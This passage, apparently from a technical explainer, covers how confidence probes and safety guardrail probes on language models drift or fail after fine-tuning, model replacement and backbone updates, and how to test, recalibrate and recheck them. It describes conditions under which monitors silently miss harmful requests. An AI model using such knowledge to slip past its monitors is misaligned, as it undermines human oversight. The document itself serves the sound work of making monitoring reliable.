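| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.7 | 63.2 | 86.6 |

The base direction still raises and lowers stated confidence in all three models, but the same amount of steering lowers it by 49 points in Llama and by 13 in Qwen. Confidence without steering changed too, as the base version of Llama had averaged only 45 to 52 per cent, depending on the questions. The experiment tests whether the direction affects what the model writes, so it doesn't show whether a frozen probe would read the model's confidence correctly.

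*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence signals on the same questions before and after fine-tuning three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by at most about six points, but several signals became better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, LoRA raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.815 to 0.853 and that of the answer's total probability from 0.815 to 0.866. The AUROC of average token entropy fell slightly, from 0.846 to 0.830. Refitted correctness probes gave mixed results.

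The gains were associated with answers becoming more uniform in length, but prompting with examples of short answers did not reproduce the gains. If fine-tuning makes both right and wrong answers more uniform, agreement among samples could rise for both. A threshold set before fine-tuning would then let more wrong answers through, even though the ranking had improved.

The fine-tuning method affects where in a reasoning model's reasoning its confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions from a stronger model, reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers, and on-policy distillation used the stronger model to guide each token of the smaller model's own attempts. Their confidence signal measures how concentrated the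 model's probabilities are on a few next tokens. They first measured it before any reasoning to predict whether a majority vote over many attempts would be correct. They then tested whether voting only among the most confident tenth of attempts improved accuracy.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts | Accuracy, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
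| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to be more confident before problems it then failed than before those it solved. In the factor model, the loading had changed sign, which shifting the threshold cannot correct. After the model had reasoned for a while, its confidence became useful for choosing among attempts. The distilled model's confidence was informative at first, but late in the reasoning it became higher for wrong attempts than for right ones. A system that uses confidence before reasoning to pick out hard problems and send them to a larger model could therefore work after distillation but choose the wrong problems after reinforcement learning. The study covers only mathematics and four versions of one model, but the versions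 had the same origin, so the differences between them come from the training.

### Replacement by a different model

A frozen probe can't be applied directly to an unrelated model. The hidden states may have a different number of dimensions, and even when the number is the same, the dimensions don't have the same meaning in both models. Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that standard probes performed at chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose hidden states are the same size (*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*).

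Their solution describes each case by its distances from a fixed set of examples called anchors. (These are reference prompts, not the anchor items of DIF analysis.) For each prompt, they join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. If u is the vector for a new case and v the vector for an anchor, the distance is the angle between them:

arccos(u·v / (|u||v|))

With 300 anchors, every case becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. The developer trains a probe on the first model's angles, runs the same anchors through the second model, and applies the probe unchanged, without needing labels for the second model.

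A toy example shows why this can work. In the first model, a case has the hidden state (1, 0) and two anchors have (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the angles between the case and the anchors are 45 and 90 degrees. A second model rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees and doubles its length, which puts the case at (0, 2) and the anchors at (−2, 2) and (−2, 0). The angles are still 45 and 90 degrees, even though the hidden states look unrelated to those in the first model. Adding the same vector to every hidden state, however, changes the angles. If the first model's states all moved by (3, 0), the angles would be about 14 and 18 degrees, and a frozen probe could give quite different scores.

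In the table, the transferred probes come from whichever source model's probe did best on the other source models. All figures are AUROCs.

| Target | Probe from the same model | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a MATH solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Correct option, MMLU (two options) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (two options) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe exchange, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
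| Unsafe exchange, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |

Only the first row tests a confidence probe in the strict sense. The probe read the first 128 tokens of a solution, and the transferred version matched a standard probe trained on the new model (0.779). Ashuach and colleagues' results for mathematics suggest that this could largely be because the same problems are difficult for both models.

Transfer can also fail, and because the anchors are unlabeled, a developer would discover the failure only by grading some of the new model's answers. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probes had an AUROC of only about 0.52, while probes trained on that model reached almost 0.79. Transfer to the same model had worked in the trivia tests. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama 3.2 3B performed near chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well.

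For updates to the same model, angles may be more stable than raw hidden states. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on refusal data, following Duan's design, and found that the anchored probes held up better than standard ones. Across tasks, however, transfer between models reduced recall at a 10 per cent false alarm rate more than it reduced AUROC. A monitor operates at a single false alarm rate, so AUROC alone makes the transfer look better than it would be in use.

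### Adding a scalar test

A scalar test would check whether a single change in the model's reliability can explain how much the average scores of several signals changed. In this invented example, all loadings are 1 and the figures are changes in average log-odds after an update.

| Signal | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | +1 | 0 |
| P(True) | +1 | 0 |
| Agreement among samples | +1 | 0 |
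| Realigned probe | 0 | +1 |

After the first update, the simplest explanation is that the model became more reliable and the probe's intercept fell by 1, as in the realignment example. After the second, the model is no more reliable than before, but the probe's intercept has risen by 1. A developer who monitored only the probe's average score would accept the first update and investigate the second, although the threshold is wrong after both.

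This reasoning holds only if the other signals keep their meaning, which the results on post-training make doubtful. It is safer to also grade a sample of answers from both versions and run a DIF analysis with model version as the group. This would separate a real improvement in the model from a shift in the probe.

No published study appears to have followed a confidence probe through successive model versions in this way. Hu and colleagues collected much of the data such a test needs, including graded answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning, seven signals for each answer, and hidden states. They analysed how well the signals ranked the answers, which doesn't show whether a given score still corresponded to the same chance of being right after fine-tuning.

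## Deciding whether to keep, adjust or withdraw a deployed probe

A failed invariance test is not always a reason to stop using a probe. With enough graded answers, almost any two groups will differ significantly, and some differences have little effect on what the system does. A developer can reach a decision in this order:

1. State what the system does with the score.
2. List what has to stay the same across groups for that use.
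3. Test those properties in the groups that occur in real traffic.
4. Express any failure as extra errors at the threshold the system uses.
5. Choose a response that fits the cause.

### What each use requires

| Use of the score | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Ranking answers within one group, such as reviewing the least certain law answers first | The score still rises with the chance of being right in that group |
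| Ranking answers from several groups in one queue | Also equal slopes and intercepts |
| Comparing average scores between groups | Equal slopes and intercepts (scalar invariance) |
| Releasing answers above one fixed threshold | Equal slopes, intercepts and noise, if equally reliable answers should have the same chance of release. For the same error rate among released answers, the share that is right above the threshold must be equal |
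| Reading the score as a probability | Calibration in every group |

The same test result can therefore rule out a probe for one use but not for another. Llama's French-trained probe ranked Spanish answers well but was far too confident about them. A developer could still use it to sort Spanish answers for review, but its scores would mislead users if shown as probabilities.

The groups to test are the subjects, languages and prompt templates in the system's own logs. A tax service that receives questions only in English and Polish gains nothing from a probe's good results in Japanese.

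### Screening the signal first

Before comparing groups, it is worth checking that the signal tracks correctness at all. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the scales that clinical questionnaires use to catch people who answer "true" to everything. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it. The screen computes the share of wrong answers that the model kept and the share of right answers that it withdrew.

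A signal is invalid if the model keeps at least 95 per cent of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. In each case, sampling error must also be unlikely to explain the result. A signal is valid only if the model withdraws wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. Most of the remaining cases are indeterminate.

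Cacioli screened 20 models on 452 two-option questions and classed 15 as valid, four as indeterminate and one, DeepSeek-R1, as invalid because it withdrew 95 per cent of its right answers. Two of the indeterminate models kept 96 per cent of their wrong answers but made only 24 and 27 errors, too few for a verdict. Confirming that a model keeps nearly all its wrong answers takes 35 errors if it keeps every one, and 139 if it keeps 95 per cent. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90 per cent of the time.

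The verdicts also depend on how the tester asks for confidence. Three Gemma 3 models passed with the keep-or-withdraw question, but their stated percentages on MMLU had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58. DeepSeek-R1 failed with the keep-or-withdraw question, but its stated percentages reached an AUROC of 0.77. For stated percentages, the verdict also depends on the cut-off. When 50% or more counted as high confidence, 24 of 33 models were invalid because they almost never stated a lower percentage. With cut-offs of 90% to 95%, 28 or 29 were valid. A developer should therefore screen the same signal that the system uses, at the same threshold.

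An earlier paper, Cacioli's *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), tested the screen through selective prediction, in which a system gives only the answers it is most confident about. Models that passed the screen did much better, but Cacioli has since withdrawn the claim that this validates the screen. The screen and the selective-prediction test used the same questions and the same keep-or-withdraw choices, so they were bound to agree. The most dramatic result, that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 11 per cent on its most confident tenth of answers, was also false, because the software had recorded 71 refusals to answer as confident errors. In the corrected data, the model's accuracy stays near 98 per cent.

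The earlier paper also gives AUROCs for separate groups of questions, called cognitive tracks. The table shows four models that passed the screen, with their total errors from the corrected paper.

| Model | Learning | Metacognition | Social cognition | Attention | Executive function | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.945 | 0.741 | 0.965 | 32 |
| Qwen Coder 480B | 0.603 | 0.558 | 0.713 | 0.850 | 0.791 | 40 |
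| GPT-5.4 | 0.540 | 0.744 | 0.814 | 0.763 | 0.577 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.649 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.466 | 0.626 | 47 |

A model that passes overall can apparently be near chance on one track, as Haiku is on attention. But Sonnet made only about six errors per track, which gives each of its AUROCs a standard error of roughly 0.1, so much of the spread could be chance. (On a sixth track, Sonnet had an AUROC of 0.485, but the corrected paper excludes that track because the automatic grading was unreliable.)

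### Measuring failure at the threshold

Fit indices such as CFI don't show how much harm a failure of invariance does. In 2004, Roger Millsap and Oi-man Kwok proposed a more practical measure, which is how many more people a test would misclassify because its parameters differ across groups. Lai, Kwok and colleagues provide software for calculating this in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy* (2017). They found 79 studies that cited the 2004 paper and tested invariance on real data, but only one had carried out the analysis.

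The method starts from the factor model's estimates for each group. If θ has mean α and variance ψ, a score with intercept τ, loading λ and residual variance ω has

mean = τ + λα

variance = λ²ψ + ω

correlation with θ = λ√ψ / √(λ²ψ + ω)

If θ and the score are both normally distributed, these figures determine their joint distribution. The developer then chooses a cut-off on θ, above which an answer is reliable enough to release. This cut-off and the system's threshold on the score divide the cases into four parts: reliable answers released, reliable answers withheld, unreliable answers released and unreliable answers withheld. The developer calculates the size of each part twice, once with the group's own parameters and once with parameters that are equal across groups. The difference between the two results is the effect of the failed invariance. Both calculations use the group's own mean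 and variance of θ, so real differences in ability don't count as bias.

Lai and colleagues show that the number of unequal parameters is a poor guide to the harm they cause. In one invented example, three of four items had different intercepts in the two groups, but the differences nearly cancelled out, so the share of suitable people in the disadvantaged group whom the test selected fell only from 63.8 to 62.7 per cent. When two loadings were also smaller in that group and one intercept difference was larger, the share fell to 52.9 per cent.

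One real example is a depression questionnaire given to older people in China and the Netherlands. Over the full questionnaire, requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by 0.014, only slightly more than Chen's limit of 0.01. But on four items about positive feelings, one unequal item meant that the scale would identify 45.6 per cent of Dutch people with truly low positive feelings, instead of 60.9 per cent. A developer who looked only at CFI could easily have dismissed the problem.

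A developer who has graded answers can count the errors directly and doesn't need the factor model. The probe described earlier has a threshold of 0, and its scores average 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens to 1,000 questions in a new group when one thing changes.

| Change in the new group | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Share of released answers that are right |
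|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy 80%) | 673 | 32 | 95.5% |
| All scores 1 higher | 782 | 100 | 88.7% |
| All scores 1 lower | 400 | 5 | 98.9% |
| Slope halved | 553 | 62 | 90.0% |
| Accuracy 60% | 505 | 63 | 88.8% |

Raising every score by 1 causes 68 extra errors per 1,000 questions. Lowering every score by 1 prevents 27 errors but withholds another 273 right answers. A developer who grades only released answers would see accuracy rise to 98.9 per cent after the scores were lowered and could mistake this for an improvement, so the sample should also include some withheld answers.

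### Matching the response to the cause

Two of the changes in the table leave nearly the same share of released answers right (88.7 and 88.8 per cent), but they need different repairs. To tell them apart, the developer compares the scores of right answers with those of right answers in the original group, and does the same for wrong answers.

| What changed | Pattern in the graded answers | Response |
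|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Right and wrong answers have both moved by about the same amount, and AUROC is unchanged | Move the threshold for that group, or subtract the shift from its scores |
| Slope | The gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers is smaller or larger | Recalibrate for that group |
| Ranking lost | AUROC is near or below 0.5 | Refit the probe with graded answers from that group, or withdraw it there |
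| Target | The score follows the model's own judgement or the question's difficulty where these conflict with correctness | Withdraw the probe as a measure of correctness |
| Accuracy only | Right answers score as before, and so do wrong ones | Correct for the new base rate |

If an intercept shift has raised every score by 1, moving the threshold from 0 to 1 fully restores the original performance. If the only change is that accuracy has fallen to 60 per cent, a threshold of about 0.71 restores the share of released answers that are right to 95.5 per cent, and the system still releases 368 right answers. A developer who mistook the fall in accuracy for an intercept shift and used a threshold of 1 would release only 300 right answers.

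Recalibration can't fully repair a smaller slope if the noise stays the same. With the slope halved, the developer has to raise the threshold to about 1.17 to get back to 95.5 per cent, and the system then releases only about 200 right answers instead of 673. The recalibrated scores are accurate probabilities again, but a probe that withholds three quarters of the right answers may not be worth keeping.

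If the probe is too weak to decide alone, the system can send uncertain cases to something more reliable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. One design trusts the probe's very low and very high scores and asks a language model about the cases in between. Referring 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. A confidence monitor could instead refer cases with middle scores to a human, and use a wider middle range for groups in which the probe has a smaller slope.

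### Rechecking after an update

A model update is an obvious time to repeat the tests. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how a fixed threshold performs after an update. They used probes that detect harmful requests and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later or further-trained version, in 18 combinations of update and dataset.

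In one combination, the false alarm rate (the share of harmless requests that the probe flagged) rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. In another, the share of harmful requests that the probe caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. No AUROC changed by more than 0.006, so Duan's staleness criteria, which use AUROC, flagged none of the 18 combinations. The false alarm rate at least halved in one combination. It at least doubled in nine of the ten that started from a model without instruction tuning, and in one of the other eight. Those ten also used a different input format from the other eight, so the type of update may not be the cause.

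The change in the average score explained only part of the change in the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate changed noticeably in 22 of 63 tests, which included other layers. The shift in the average alone predicted the size of that change to within a factor of 1.5 in nine of the 22, and the shift combined with the change in spread did so in 17. A developer who corrects only the intercept will therefore often leave the threshold wrong.

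To correct the false alarm rate, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless requests through the new model and reset the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of them. In the nine combinations they tried, the false alarm rate returned to within 2 per cent of its target, although the share of harmful requests caught did not always recover. Realigning the new hidden states with the old ones was less reliable. One common method left the false alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every combination. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false alarm rate again after every update, at the target rate the system uses, because the number of failures depends on that target. At 5 per cent, for example, six combinations failed instead of 11.

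This repair is harder with a confidence probe, because an update can change which questions the model gets right. The developer can reuse a stored grade only if the model's answer is unchanged, and has to grade any changed answers. A computer can usually do this grading if there is an answer key.

Companies have published little about how they recheck probes in use, and the available accounts mostly describe testing before launch. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on one dataset and tested them on data chosen to differ from it, including much longer prompts and multi-turn conversations. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and the team needed both new probe designs and more varied training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment at Anthropic, in which a system combining probes with other classifiers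 scored real traffic without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05 per cent of that traffic.

A developer could use shadow deployment to try a confidence probe on a new model version before relying on it, but would still have to grade a sample of the answers.

### How many answers to grade

Suppose that 95 per cent of released answers were right when the developer set the threshold, and that a fall to 90 per cent in any group would be unacceptable. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of graded answers needed for a one-sided test:

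N ≥ [ (z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ ]²

Here p₀ is the original share, p₁ is the share the developer wants to detect, and δ is the difference between them. The z values come from the normal distribution. They depend on α, the chance of a false alarm, and β, the chance of missing a real fall of that size. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, they are 1.645 and 0.842:

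N ≥ [ (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 150

These must be released answers, drawn at random from the group. Because the formula is an approximation, the handbook recommends adding 1/δ to its result, which is 20 answers here. With 170 answers, the developer would raise the alarm at 14 or more errors. The exact chance of a false alarm is then 4.7 per cent, and the chance of detecting the fall is about 81 per cent. According to NIST, the approximation requires at least five expected errors, so a system whose released answers are 99 per cent right needs at least 500 answers per group.

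Several choices change the number, as the table shows (without the extra 1/δ).

| Test | Graded answers per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 95% to 90%, one group | 150 |
| The same, with 20 groups and a correction for multiple tests | 299 |
| Detect a fall from 95% to 93%, one group | 822 |
| Show that the share is above 90%, if it is really 95% | 184 |

If a developer tests 20 groups in which the probe works properly, each at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent without correcting for multiple tests. Dividing the 5 per cent among the groups lowers the rate for each test to 0.25 per cent and raises the z value to 2.807. This doubles the required sample to about 300 per group, or 6,000 in all.

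The last row is for a developer who wants positive evidence before keeping the probe. Its test requires the developer to show that a group is good enough, so a small sample makes a pass less likely. The other tests pass a group unless the errors show a problem, which is harder to detect in a small sample. The last test is the better choice where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

### What the tests can't cover

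All of these calculations assume correct grades, which are hardest to get where the model is more accurate than its graders. Suppose 95 per cent of released answers are right but the graders reject one right answer in 20. The measured share of right answers is then about 90 per cent, and a sound probe fails. If the true share has fallen to 90 per cent but the graders accept half of the wrong answers, the measured share is 95 per cent and the failure goes unnoticed. Collecting more answers doesn't reduce either error. Software tests and formal proofs can settle some questions in programming and mathematics, but there is no such check for a disputed medical diagnosis.

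Rare groups are hard to test even with perfect graders. If a system releases 1,000 answers a day and one in 1,000 is in Javanese, collecting 150 Javanese answers takes about five months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Combinations of subject and language are rarer still. A system that covers 30 subjects in 40 languages has 1,200 combinations, and testing each with 150 answers would take 180,000 graded answers. A probe that works for law in English and for history in Swahili may still fail on law in Swahili. Until a group has enough graded answers, the developer can send its cases to human review or apply a stricter threshold, though a stricter threshold helps only if the probe still ranks answers well in that group.

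Results for the tested groups are also weak evidence about the others. Shire and Kim point out that labelled test prompts for particular categories of harm protect only those categories. If a developer picked 20 groups at random from a long list and the probe truly worked in all of them, the developer could be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in no more than about 14 per cent of the groups on the list. Developers usually choose groups that are common or easy to grade, which makes the evidence weaker still. Grading a random sample of all released answers would reveal a failure in a large group that nobody had listed, but a group that makes up 1 per cent of traffic would contribute only one or two answers to a sample of 150.
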